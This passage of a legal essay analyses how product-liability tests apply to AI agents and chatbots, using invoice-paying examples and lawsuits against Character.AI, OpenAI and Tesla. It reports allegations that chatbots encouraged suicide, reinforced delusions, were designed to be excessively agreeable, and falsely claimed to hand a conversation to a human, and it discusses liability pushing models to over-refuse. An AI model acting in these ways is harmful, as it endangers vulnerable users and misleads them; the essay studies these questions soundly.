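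Much of an agent's caution comes from training. Developers show the underlying model examples and reward it for good responses until it tends to behave as they want, but no line of code forbids the model to pay a forger. A plaintiff could perhaps prove the developer's intention from its training guidelines, but the same records might show that the developer had measured how often the model failed and released it anyway.

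Geistfeld's description fits best when a developer gives the agent a written instruction, such as "never pay a forged invoice", which a plaintiff would certainly quote. The developer could avoid the problem by writing "hold invoices that look suspicious" instead, but that might protect users no better. Liability should not depend on that choice of words. So Geistfeld seems right that a developer's intention is a poor standard for judging software, even if fewer safeguards are coded as goals than he assumes.

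American courts may be less ready to impose the tax than Geistfeld fears. In the case of the pickup truck whose axle came loose, the Texas Supreme Court required the plaintiff to show a specific deviation from the maker's specifications, not just a malfunction. Under that rule, a developer would be hard to hold liable if its specification gave a measured success rate, but more exposed if the specification said only "do not pay forgers."

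### How much should depend on the warning?

Under the tort warranty, a developer's liability for a safeguard depends heavily on what it tells users beforehand. Courts have already decided some expectations claims on the basis of warnings. In a Washington case that Masterman and Viscusi describe, a baby in a walker pulled a tea kettle down by its cord and was burned. The walker came with instructions never to leave a child unattended and to keep the walker away from hot surfaces. The court held that these instructions were enough to warn the ordinary consumer of the danger.

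FDLI's *Black v. DJO Global, Inc* (2022) discusses a plaintiff who suffered a second-degree burn from a medical device and tried to prove a manufacturing defect under the malfunction theory, without an expert. The device's label listed skin burns as a risk. Such a burn is weak evidence of a malfunction because it can happen when the device works properly.

Masterman and Viscusi's experiment offers some support for relying on warnings, since the students accepted risks they had been told about. But each student considered only one product, with the chance of a defect and its cost given in figures. The developer of a general-purpose agent would have to say how often its safeguards miss forged invoices, hidden instructions, mistaken deletions and many other problems, and users who ignore a one-line notice are unlikely to study a table of failure rates.

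The rates would not stay accurate for long either. Forgers change their methods once they learn what a filter catches, so a filter that stopped three-quarters of forgeries in March might stop half of them in June. The developer could then be liable for breaking the warranty even though its software had not changed. That would give it a good reason to keep testing the filter, but also a reason to publish a low figure at the start. If it told users that the filter stopped only one forgery in ten, the filter could get much worse before the developer owed anyone damages.

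Geistfeld's earlier work contains a partial answer. According to Gregory Keating's review for Jotwell, *Strict Products Liability 2.0* (2021) separates malfunctions from disputes over design. When consumers don't know how safe a design could be, a court should ask what a well-informed consumer would want, weighing risks against benefits from that consumer's point of view. Under this approach, people who know of a danger can still have a claim. Geistfeld's example is a car without airbags, which buyers might accept only because nobody sells them anything safer. A user who had been warned about a weak fraud filter could make the same argument.

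Keating objects that well-informed consumers may want different amounts of safety. If they do, the approach reproduces the disagreement it is supposed to settle. Keating also doubts that it can explain how Nancy Denny's Bronco could pass one test and fail the other. These objections are weaker against the tort warranty. A programmer and a householder who both learn that a filter stops three-quarters of forgeries will expect the same thing of it, whatever they would have preferred. They may still disagree about whether the developer should have built a better filter. To prove that it should have, the householder would have to show what a better filter could have caught, what it would have cost and how many genuine bills it would have held up.

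## What would reasonable safety require of an AI agent?

Under the risk-utility test, a court usually judges a product by comparing it with something safer. In *Tincher*, the family's experts compared a thin steel gas pipe with one whose wall was ten times thicker. The right comparison is less obvious for an AI agent that pays bills. A lawyer could compare it with a human clerk, a rival company's agent, the same agent with an added safeguard, or no agent at all.

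Suppose again that the agent sends two of every 1,000 payments to the wrong account and that each mistake costs its user $2,000. The table uses the earlier figures for the clerks and the confirmation step, and an invented figure for the rival.

| Comparator | Wrong payments per 1,000 | What the agent's users lose or save by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary clerk | 3 | Save $2,000 |
| An unusually careful clerk | 0.5 | Lose $3,000 |
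| The best rival agent | 1 | Lose $2,000 |
| The same agent with a confirmation step | 0.5 | Lose $3,000, less the $1,200 cost of the step |

The agent looks safe beside the ordinary clerk and dangerous beside everything else, so the choice of comparator could decide the case.

### Careful and competent humans

British law compares self-driving vehicles with human drivers. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport published a draft in *Automated vehicles* (2026) and explained that it had chosen a higher standard than the average driver because average drivers include people who are drunk or distracted. Rane makes the same point about the reasonable person of negligence law, who never texts at the wheel although the average person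 sometimes does.

This standard is easier to describe than to measure. In workshops for the department, members of the public mostly described careful and competent driving in terms of behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a speed to suit the conditions, and rarely in terms of crash rates. The draft principles also describe it through behaviours. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more exact definition, a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the government plans to put the principles before Parliament in 2027. The principles will guide decisions about which vehicles may use the roads, but they don't determine who pays after a crash.

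A behavioural standard would suit some of an agent's work. A careful bookkeeper phones a supplier to confirm a change to its bank details, and a court could ask whether the agent did anything equivalent. But a developer can be at fault even when its agent behaves as a careful person would. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who asks an AI model whether a wild mushroom is edible. The model looks up the mushroom in a database that its developer supplied, finds an entry that wrongly lists it as edible, and answers yes. A careful person with the same database might have given the same answer, but that shouldn't excuse a developer that chose the database carelessly.

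Ramakrishnan wants courts to judge the developer's decisions, not the model's conduct. If courts judged only the model's conduct, a developer worried about misuse would have a reason to choose training the model to refuse suspicious requests over checking users' identities, even where the checks would prevent more harm.

### When machines set the standard

Ryan Abbott, a law professor whom Ramakrishnan quotes, expects that humans will eventually be judged against AI. Once AI is safer than people and can practically replace them, Abbott argues, it "should set the baseline for the new standard of care". The human clerk who makes three errors would then be compared with the agent that makes two. Herbosch also thinks that negligence law may sometimes require people to use AI, and cites a 2018 Ontario case in which a lawyer who hadn't used AI tools couldn't charge for all the time spent. That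 case was about fees, but a court that expects professionals to use AI to save money may come to expect them to use it for safety.

Using other AI systems as the baseline also creates difficulties. Ramakrishnan supposes that nearly all competent doctors come to use one model to diagnose a certain illness. A court that compared the model's error rate with theirs would be comparing the model with itself, and could never find it below standard. If the court looked at other models instead, it would have to decide whether to include only those that use as much computing power, do the same job, or have the same software around them. For a general-purpose assistant that runs somebody's house and accidentally burns it down, no group of humans or AI systems is an obvious comparison.

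These objections matter much less when a court compares the agent with the same agent plus one safeguard, because the court then doesn't need a reference group. This is also the comparison that fits the Third Restatement's requirement of a reasonable alternative design. The other comparisons can still provide evidence. A rival's agent may prove that a safeguard is feasible, and the clerk's record helps show how much good the agent does.

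Courts rarely compare selling a product with not selling it, since that amounts to deciding whether anybody should sell it. But some agents may be too dangerous to release in any version. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that negligence law can't deal with them, because if nobody knows how to prevent a failure, there is no precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a large risk nobody can control may itself be careless. That seems right in principle, though judges have been reluctant to rule that a whole activity is unreasonable.

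### One payment or a thousand

Paying a single forged invoice looks bad in court, and jurors won't see the 998 payments that went to the right place. General Motors similarly complained in *Soule* that a jury considers one accident when the designer had to consider them all.

Mark Geistfeld proposes that courts judge the design of a driverless car's operating system by the fleet's average safety record, whatever the circumstances of a particular crash, because the same system drives every car in the fleet. Under his proposal, the design is reasonably safe if testing before sale shows that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional cars. The maker would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, which it could do by telling them the annual insurance premium, and would stay strictly liable for faulty hardware and programming errors. Two German law professors, Gerhard Wagner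 and Ruth Janal, have also proposed judging AI systems by their average performance.

Some of the necessary data already exists. *Automated vehicles* cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo covering 56.7 million driverless miles, which found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. That is far better than twice as safe. But American roads see just over one death for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had less than one fatal crash on average over that distance. We can therefore learn a good deal about injuries from this record, but very little about deaths.

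Judging an agent by its average performance gives developers a target that they can test before release, and it doesn't punish a developer that has cut errors from three to one for the one that remains. But a product can beat the target and still lack a cheap safeguard. If the clerk makes three errors per 1,000 payments, an agent must make no more than 1.5 to be twice as safe. If an agent makes 1.4, and a check costing $100 would reduce this to one and save users $800, Geistfeld's rule would let the developer leave the check out, while the risk-utility test would make it liable for doing so.

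Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, calls a blanket exemption from liability for products that reach a safety threshold "fatally flawed". A good average safety record is still relevant, because it shows what users would lose if liability drove the agent off the market. But it is not a defense against a plaintiff who can point to a worthwhile improvement.

### Mistakes that no clerk would make

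The average also depends on whether the court counts errors or their cost. Suppose a different agent makes one ordinary error in every 1,000 payments, costing $2,000. Once in every 10,000 payments, it also makes an error no clerk would make, sending a firm's whole payroll to a stranger and losing $40,000. If the court counts errors, the agent easily passes as twice as safe as the ordinary clerk, because it makes 1.1 errors per 1,000 payments and the clerk makes three. But the agent's errors cost $2,000 + $4,000 = $6,000 per 1,000 payments, the same as the clerk's.

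Comparing the money lost instead of the number of errors solves that problem for payments, but the problem is harder to solve when the losses are of different kinds. Some medical AI systems raise more false alarms than doctors do but miss fewer illnesses. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a court weighs a needless biopsy against a missed cancer.

Strange mistakes can also do more damage than a laboratory test suggests. Rane argues that researchers should study the type of mistake an AI system makes as well as the number, and ask whether a person could understand it, work around it and limit the harm. Office routines have developed around the mistakes clerks make, such as swapping two digits, and colleagues often catch them in time, but those routines don't include checking whether the payroll has gone to a stranger. Tests that count errors before anyone can correct them will therefore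 understate the harm from strange ones.

Copies of an agent also share the same weaknesses, so their mistakes are less spread out than those of clerks. A forger who finds an invoice that fools one copy can send it to every customer using the agent that same afternoon. Even an excellent past record gives little assurance against such an attack.

Still, the strangeness of a mistake shouldn't decide liability by itself. Under the risk-utility test, liability depends on whether the developer could have prevented the mistake at a reasonable cost, and strange mistakes are often the cheapest to prevent. A rule that blocks any payment larger than the invoice would have saved the payroll and would rarely inconvenience anyone. A developer that left it out should be liable, even if its agent performs well on average. Geistfeld's exception for programming errors might not cover the case, since a habit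 that a model picked up in training isn't obviously a programming error. If no affordable check would have caught the mistake, the developer should win, although a jury applying consumer expectations would probably disagree.

The tolerable rate of failure should also depend on how much control the user has. A user who approves each step can prevent some of the harm herself, but one who bought an agent to work overnight can do little except choose whether to use it.

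### Four ways to make an agent safer

The plaintiff's expert in *Tincher* could point to a thicker pipe as a safer alternative design. A trained model has no blueprint to revise, but its developer can train it differently or change the software around it.

| Change to the agent | How a plaintiff could show that it would have helped | What it costs in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Different training | Give the same invoice to a retrained model, which often only the developer can produce | The model may refuse genuine bills or get worse at other tasks |
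| Narrower permissions, such as paying only accounts on an approved list | Check whether the forger's account was on the list | The user has to add each new supplier |
| Confirmation before irreversible steps | Show that the user would probably have said no | Interruptions, which people learn to click through |
| A second system that monitors the agent | Run a record of the agent's actions through the monitor | Delays and false alarms |

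Herbosch would also allow comparison with a product that doesn't use AI, but notes that such a product may not be a reasonable alternative if it lacks the advantages that made people want the AI.

The plaintiff's best argument is probably that the agent should have had narrower permissions, because she can make it without predicting what any model would have done. If the agent can pay only approved accounts, even a clever forgery can't make it pay another one. The user would still have to check the 20 unfamiliar accounts in every 1,000 payments, but that would take less than two hours. Narrower permissions would limit a coding agent much more, because it could do very little if it needed permission to change files or install anything.

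User confirmations are less reliable than they appear. In Yan's experiment, people who had asked to be consulted approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Herbosch points out that people struggle to pay continuous attention to routine work and become less vigilant when they often have to override warnings. An agent that asks about all 1,000 payments might therefore prevent fewer losses than one that asks only about the 20 going to unfamiliar accounts. A sensible expert would propose the second design, which is also cheaper.

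A plaintiff who blames the training has the hardest task. She has to suggest what else the developer should have trained the model to do and show that the result would have been better, usually without the developer's data or computers. Herbosch explains that the victim of a driverless car crash might have to show that the developer should have anticipated and tested for that particular kind of crash. Testing for every imaginable kind would be impossible. A later version of the agent might be evidence that better training was feasible, but the developer can reply that many other things were changed too.

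### Would the safeguard have prevented this loss?

In a civil case, a plaintiff who identifies a better design must also show that it would more likely than not have prevented her own loss. This rule can produce odd results when applied to an agent's errors.

Suppose each error costs a user $2,000, and better training would have cut the agent's errors from 2 to 1.2 per 1,000 payments without adding new ones. Because the training would have prevented only 40 per cent of errors, no user can show that it would more likely than not have prevented her loss. Nobody recovers anything, although the developer's omission costs users $1,600 per 1,000 payments. Now suppose the training would have cut errors to 0.5 per 1,000. It would have prevented 75 per cent of them, so every user can recover in full, including the quarter who would have lost their money anyway. The developer then pays $4,000 per 1,000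 payments, although its omission cost users only $3,000.

Herbosch suggests borrowing a solution from medical malpractice, where some courts compensate patients for the loss of a chance of recovery. Each user would then receive $800 in the first case and $1,500 in the second. With two errors per 1,000 payments, the developer would pay $1,600 and $3,000, which equals the harm its omission caused. But courts have mostly limited this doctrine to medical cases.

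Claims about agents may need to rely on averages less than claims about medicine do. A doctor can't go back and treat the same patient differently, but an expert can give the same invoice to an agent a hundred times. If the original agent pays it in 90 trials and a retrained agent pays it in only five, the user has good evidence that retraining would have prevented her own loss. The experiment only works if the developer has kept the version of the model that made the payment, along with its settings and everything it had read.

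### Is bad training data a manufacturing defect?

Herbosch's proposal to treat bad training data as a manufacturing defect would also help plaintiffs who blame the training, because liability for such defects is strict. Whether bad data counts as a departure from the maker's plan depends on what the "product" is. If the product includes the whole process that created the model, the data is part of the design. If it is only the finished system that turns a request into a response, the data is more like an ingredient, and bad data is like the poisonous fish oil in Prosser's butter. Herbosch thinks the right definition may vary by case, depending, for instance, on whether the developer or the deployer did most of the training. No established case law treats data this way.

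The comparison with ingredients works for some bad data. If the developer meant to train a fraud filter on genuine and forged invoices, and somebody labelled a thousand of the forgeries as genuine, the result departs from the plan much as a car with a missing screw does. But more often the complaint will be that the data contained too few forgeries, or only old-fashioned ones. Every example is then what the developer intended, and the court has to decide how many more the developer should have collected. That depends on what they would have cost and how many losses they would have prevented, so the court must again weigh risk and utility. Under the rule from the pickup truck case, a plaintiff in Texas would also have to identify a specific departure from the developer's specifications.

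### Logs, tests and technical standards

An expert can't repeat the agent's decision without a log of what it read, what it did and which safeguards were running. The EU's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. Herbosch would go further and make good records part of the care every developer and deployer owes. Shifting the burden of proof to developers would also give them a reason to keep records.

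A court can also examine an agent's safeguards. *Operational Agency* proposes treating the agent's safety architecture as a stand-in for the standard of care, so that judges can evaluate human choices without deciding what the AI "meant" to do. This is practical, but the court would need to see how well the safeguards work, because a developer could otherwise defend itself by listing many filters that stop very little.

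Pre-release tests show what the developer knew and what it was aiming for. They are more useful for common failures than for rare ones. To be 95 per cent confident that its agent erases a disk in fewer than one task in a million, a developer would have to watch it complete about three million tasks without an erasure, and those tasks would have to resemble what customers ask for. For very rare disasters, a back-up that the agent can't alter or delete is better evidence of care than a test score.

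Technical standards could spare each jury from deciding afresh how much testing is enough. A proposed United Nations regulation on automated driving would require makers to monitor their vehicles in use and to present a structured safety case, meaning claims about safety with arguments and evidence for each. According to *Automated vehicles*, the regulation is expected to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopt it. A similar standard for general-purpose agents would be harder to write, because nobody can list all the jobs people will give them.

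Under the Third Restatement, a product that violates a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses, but compliance doesn't prove that a product is safe. Judges give an industry's own customs even less deference. In 1932 Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although most other tugs had none either. He reasoned that an entire industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Developers of AI agents have less time than tugboat owners did to agree on good practice before it goes out of date.

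Geistfeld would give regulation more weight. If a federal agency adopted the twice-as-safe threshold for driverless cars, a maker that complied would also satisfy tort law in most states. That would make liability much more predictable, but it would also extend the threshold's weakness nationwide, since no state's courts could require a cheap safeguard that the regulation left out.

### If nobody can see inside the agent

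Some scholars think this evidence will rarely be good enough. *Whose Robot Is It Anyway* (2020) argued that neither negligence nor product liability is adequate for AI robots, partly because people can't predict or explain what the robots do. It found strict liability inadequate too, and suggested supplementary rules instead. In mainstream tort theory, as Geistfeld describes it, the difficulty of proof is a reason to make developers strictly liable.

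But the risk-utility test doesn't require an explanation of the agent's reasoning. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that courts can apply the standards of reasonable conduct and defective design without examining how an AI reached its decisions, because these standards don't depend on anybody's state of mind. The user in the invoice case has to prove that a confirmation step was feasible and would have stopped the payment. She can do that without knowing why the model accepted the forgery. Casey adds that when faulty software killed people in the past, plaintiffs established fault without finding the faulty line of code.

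Ramakrishnan would let flagrant failures serve as evidence of carelessness. If a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong for a person, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety, the plaintiff could go before a jury without other proof. A stricter version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan also notes that plaintiffs have already alleged specific lapses, with several lawsuits claiming that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week before it released a model.

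These replies answer the objection for missing safeguards and outrageous behaviour, but less well for an ordinary mistake that better training would have made rarer, since a court may never learn that the training was possible. Strict liability has an advantage in such cases, because a developer that pays for every error has a reason to improve the training anyway.

### Paying for every error

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability would make developers suppress useful abilities. Suppose a user asks for code that most people would use harmlessly but a malicious person could use to injure somebody. A developer that must pay for any misuse, and earns little from the good the code does, will have its model refuse. A subsidy, which economists sometimes propose to correct this, would be hard to design. A general subsidy for AI development wouldn't make this refusal any less profitable, and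 a subsidy for particular answers would be too complicated to run. Herbosch, who otherwise favours strict liability for developers, makes an exception for systems that bring large benefits to people who don't pay for them.

The second objection is that strict liability would make consumers pay for overlapping insurance. Suppose an AI household robot breaks its owner's arm. Her health insurance pays for the hospital. If the developer is strictly liable, its liability insurance covers the same injury, and she pays for both policies through her own premiums and the price of the robot. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability would greatly increase this duplication, and that consumers would be worse off unless the gain in safety exceeded the extra cost.

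Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are less worried about insurance. Many existing policies already cover AI liability without mentioning it, and they expect insurers to develop specific AI cover as they did for cyber risks. Cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. This is a good answer to the fear that developers won't find insurance, but it doesn't address Geistfeld's concern about paying twice for insurance that is easy to buy. That concern is weaker when an agent pays a forger, because few households have insurance against that.

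The third objection applies to disasters large enough to bankrupt the developer. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. In the table, the developer's expected cost is the price of the programme plus $5 billion multiplied by the chance of losing it. Society's expected cost includes the full $200 billion.

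| Safety programme | Price | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is much better for everybody else. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law does better because a careful developer can escape liability altogether. On these figures, that is true if courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the developer will then pay $50 million for it and owe nothing, rather than the $60 million that the basic one would cost. But a court that weighed costs and benefits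 correctly would require the comprehensive programme. The developer would then have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, and it would rather spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy. Neither rule produces enough care when victims could not collect compensation for most of the harm. Ramakrishnan accepts that liability alone is inadequate for the worst risks and wants the government to regulate frontier AI before harm occurs.

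Zachary Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, agrees that potential catastrophes call for specific legislation. But Henderson mainly objects that "AI" covers activities with very different dangers, from using a treadmill to using a demolition robot, and that no theory of tort law can justify treating all of them more strictly than the same activities without AI. Under such a rule, a firm would owe the supplier money if its careful AI agent paid a forger, but not if an equally careful clerk did.

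*Just Strict Liability* defends that difference by arguing that people owe each other care, and that those who hand a task to a machine that can't perceive or act like a human have given up on providing that care. It concludes that they should compensate anyone the machine hurts, even if using it was reasonable. The argument has some appeal when a hospital replaces a nurse, but less when a firm replaces a clerk who makes three errors with an agent that makes two. Strict liability for the agent alone could persuade that firm to keep the clerk.

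For an agent that pays household bills, most of these objections are fairly weak. The agent's errors won't bankrupt the developer, and most of its benefits go to the people who pay for it. But strict liability adds less in California, where the developer must justify the agent's design and so already has some reason to improve training that courts can't easily examine.

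## Which test have courts and lawmakers applied to AI?

No American court appears to have decided which test applies to the design of an AI agent. Families have sued over chatbots, and in California they rely on both tests, but judges have mostly ruled on whether such cases can go ahead. Several states have sued instead under consumer protection laws, whose standards are rather similar but worded differently.

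### Is software a product?

Strict product liability applies only to products. The European Union's new directive explicitly includes software, but American law hasn't settled whether software is a product. Section 402A doesn't define "product", though its comments give examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, but it also covers other things, such as electricity, if people distribute and use them similarly enough. The defence lawyers Segura and Lanphear write that the prevailing view for decades was that software didn't qualify, and they describe three ways judges have begun to depart from that view.

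A federal judge in California took the first approach in 2023, in a large group of lawsuits over social media. The companies argued that their platforms were services. The judge compared each allegedly defective function with features of tangible products, and found a counterpart for every function she analysed. In a case about the dating app Grindr, a judge in Florida took a second approach and considered the app as a whole, reasoning that the company had designed it, marketed it to the public and made money from it, as a manufacturer does. That opinion was only a recommendation, and the parties ended the case before anyone adopted it.

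The third approach separates a program's design from its content. Courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. For example, they rejected claims that a video game had inspired a player to stab a boy and that the literature of Dungeons & Dragons was defective.

Looking at one function at a time would suit some parts of an AI agent better than others. A spending cap has an obvious counterpart in a cheque book that needs two signatures. A counterpart for the way a model interprets an instruction is harder to find. The closest is a human assistant, whose work the law would call a service.

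A dispute in Ohio about Uber's app shows that a plaintiff's claims can depend on whether software is classed as a product. Uber argued that the state's product liability statute had abolished older kinds of claims about products, including the plaintiff's negligence claim. It also agreed that its app wasn't a product under the statute. If the courts accepted both positions, the plaintiff couldn't sue under the statute or for negligence in the app's design. In July 2025 a federal judge referred the question to Ohio's Supreme Court.

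### A chatbot's design and its words

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters, in April 2023. He came to feel he was in love with one of them, and in February 2024 he killed himself moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on similar technology.

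In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Conway of the federal court in Orlando had to decide whether Garcia's claims could proceed, assuming her allegations were true. Conway held that the company's app was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than "ideas or expressions within the app". She classed the failure to check users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content as alleged design defects. She treated the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content. But she reasoned that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible, so she allowed the product liability claims to proceed.

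Conway also let claims for negligence, failure to warn and deceptive practices continue. The company had argued that the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech, but she wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a sceptical commentary on the ruling, warns that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

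Conway didn't choose between the two tests in the part of the ruling about products. Florida's Supreme Court had rejected the Third Restatement's approach in *Aubin*, so Garcia had good grounds for relying on consumer expectations at trial. The app's age rating would have been useful evidence, because until August 2024 it described the app as suitable for children of 12 and over, a fairly definite statement to parents. But the company settled, as Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, and no jury decided whether the app was defective.

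Design and content are hard to separate in a trained model. Conway treated the characters' mannerisms as design, although many were words, such as "Uhm" and "Heh". A developer that trains a chatbot to be affectionate has made a design choice, but users experience it only through what the chatbot writes.

The line between ideas and products should cause less trouble for agents that act. In the cases about games, plaintiffs blamed the harm on ideas that had influenced someone. When an agent pays a forger or erases a disk, the loss occurs without anyone having to read or be persuaded by anything. Even sending an email can be a harmful act, for instance if an agent sends a tax return to the wrong people. Plaintiffs hurt by an agent's actions may therefore find it easier than Garcia did to show that their complaint is about a product.

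Harmful statements by an AI can also lead to defamation claims, which have their own standards of fault and use neither product test. In July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit accusing Google of defamation over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

### Pleading both tests in California

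Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their strict liability claim uses both of California's tests, as *Barker* allows.

Most of the design argument concerns a rule that OpenAI removed. According to the Raines' *First Amended Complaint*, guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching the model that Adam used, OpenAI replaced this rule with instructions to give users space to feel heard, to encourage them to seek support, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off the list of content that the model must not produce and instructed it to take extra care with those topics. No court has ruled on these allegations.

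Under the risk-benefit test, the old rule is valuable evidence because plaintiffs often struggle to prove that a safer design was feasible, and here the developer had apparently used one. OpenAI could answer that refusing has a downside too, because it turns away distressed people who might have accepted encouragement to get help. Altman made a related point in an October 2025 post reproduced in the complaint, writing that restrictions OpenAI had already introduced made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". Ford defended the Bronco in much the same way, though in California OpenAI would bear the burden of proof.

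OpenAI could not use that defence under the consumer expectations test. Whether a jury may apply that test will probably depend, again, on how the judge describes the failure. Hardly anyone would expect a program that helps with homework to encourage a child to kill himself, and no user benefits when it does. Described that way, the failure resembles the car that explodes at a stoplight. But a judge could also ask how a chatbot should respond over months of conversation with somebody who is suicidal. Ordinary users may have no shared view about when it should listen, refuse or end the conversation. OpenAI could cite *Harcourt*, the decision about the toddler and the Tesla, to argue for the second description.

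A parallel suit over the death of Zane Shamblin includes a claim that may suit the expectations test better. His family pleads that ChatGPT failed ordinary consumers' expectations and that its risks outweighed its benefits when safer designs were feasible (McGuireWoods, 2025). They also allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing the conversation to a human, but no human was there and the chatbot carried on. A jury could judge that claim without a theory of crisis counselling, because people who read such a message expect a person to reply. The message is also at least as specific as the car manual that a California court accepted as evidence in *McCabe*.

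OpenAI's answer to the Raines, filed in November 2025, is largely about causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. If a jury agreed that the design didn't contribute to his death, the claim would fail under either test. But the messages directing him to seek help could also help his parents, because they suggest that the software detected the danger repeatedly, and a lawyer could ask why it never did more than suggest help.

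In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco's Superior Court brought together the Raines' case and eleven others as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). He paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The plaintiffs make similar allegations, including that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A ruling on which test applies could affect all twelve cases, but no such ruling appears to have been published.

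### What the states ask instead

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave advice on murder, encouraged suicide and exploited children. The Florida Attorney General relies heavily on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which applies to goods and services, so claims under it can succeed even if ChatGPT isn't a product.

Under that act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. The unfairness rule is close to the risk-utility test, and both consider whether users could have protected themselves. The deception rule concerns what people were led to expect. Florida uses both rules and adds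 claims for negligence and gross negligence. Some of its deception allegations would apply to agents as well as chatbots, such as the allegation that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as able to carry out complex tasks while knowing that it often gives false information.

The two rules differ in what a company must do after it loses a case. A company that has misled people can often comply by changing what it tells them. It could stop calling its chatbot safe, or describe the dangers plainly, without changing the chatbot. If the practice is unfair, honest advertising may not be enough, and the company may have to change the product.

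Eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in its own courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that OpenAI misled consumers about safety and didn't adequately disclose known risks, in breach of state consumer protection laws. They want civil penalties, damages and orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works. Some also want limits on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values.

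OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. It also said that no system is perfect, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*. The states allege that OpenAI made a bad design choice and concealed the danger, which the second point doesn't address, though it would be a reasonable answer to someone who expected perfection.

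Consumer protection law also lets the attorneys general of the eight states make the same basic accusation, that OpenAI said ChatGPT was safer than it was, even though those laws vary by state. By contrast, families of injured users in these states who brought identical claims about ChatGPT's design would face four different rules, by Clune's count.

The eight states' suits against OpenAI may never produce a ruling on which test applies. They followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A settlement can change how a company designs its products without a court deciding what the law required.

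### Software that acts

The best-known verdict on software that acts for its user is *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on ran through the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. It hit a parked vehicle, killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it, and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and the driver responsible for the rest. Tesla's share of the damages and a punitive award came to about $243 million. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

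The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and should have kept drivers from using it on roads it wasn't designed for. The first argument is about what drivers expected, and the second is about a safer design. Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator, and said no car of the time could have prevented the crash. Florida's standard jury instructions cover both tests, and *Aubin* supports using consumer expectations. But a jury doesn't give reasons, and its verdict doesn't bind other courts, so the case can't settle which test suits AI agents.

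It does show that jurors will hold a company partly responsible even when the person who was supposed to be supervising plainly wasn't. So developers can't assume that they escape liability when a user carelessly approves an agent's action.

The case is an imperfect guide to AI agents that send messages and pay bills, because a car is clearly a product and a fatal crash is clearly physical harm. No court appears to have decided whether an agent that moved money, deleted files or broke into a computer was defective. Lawsuits about such conduct have started, however. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states' case includes the accusation about hacking agents alongside the claims about children.

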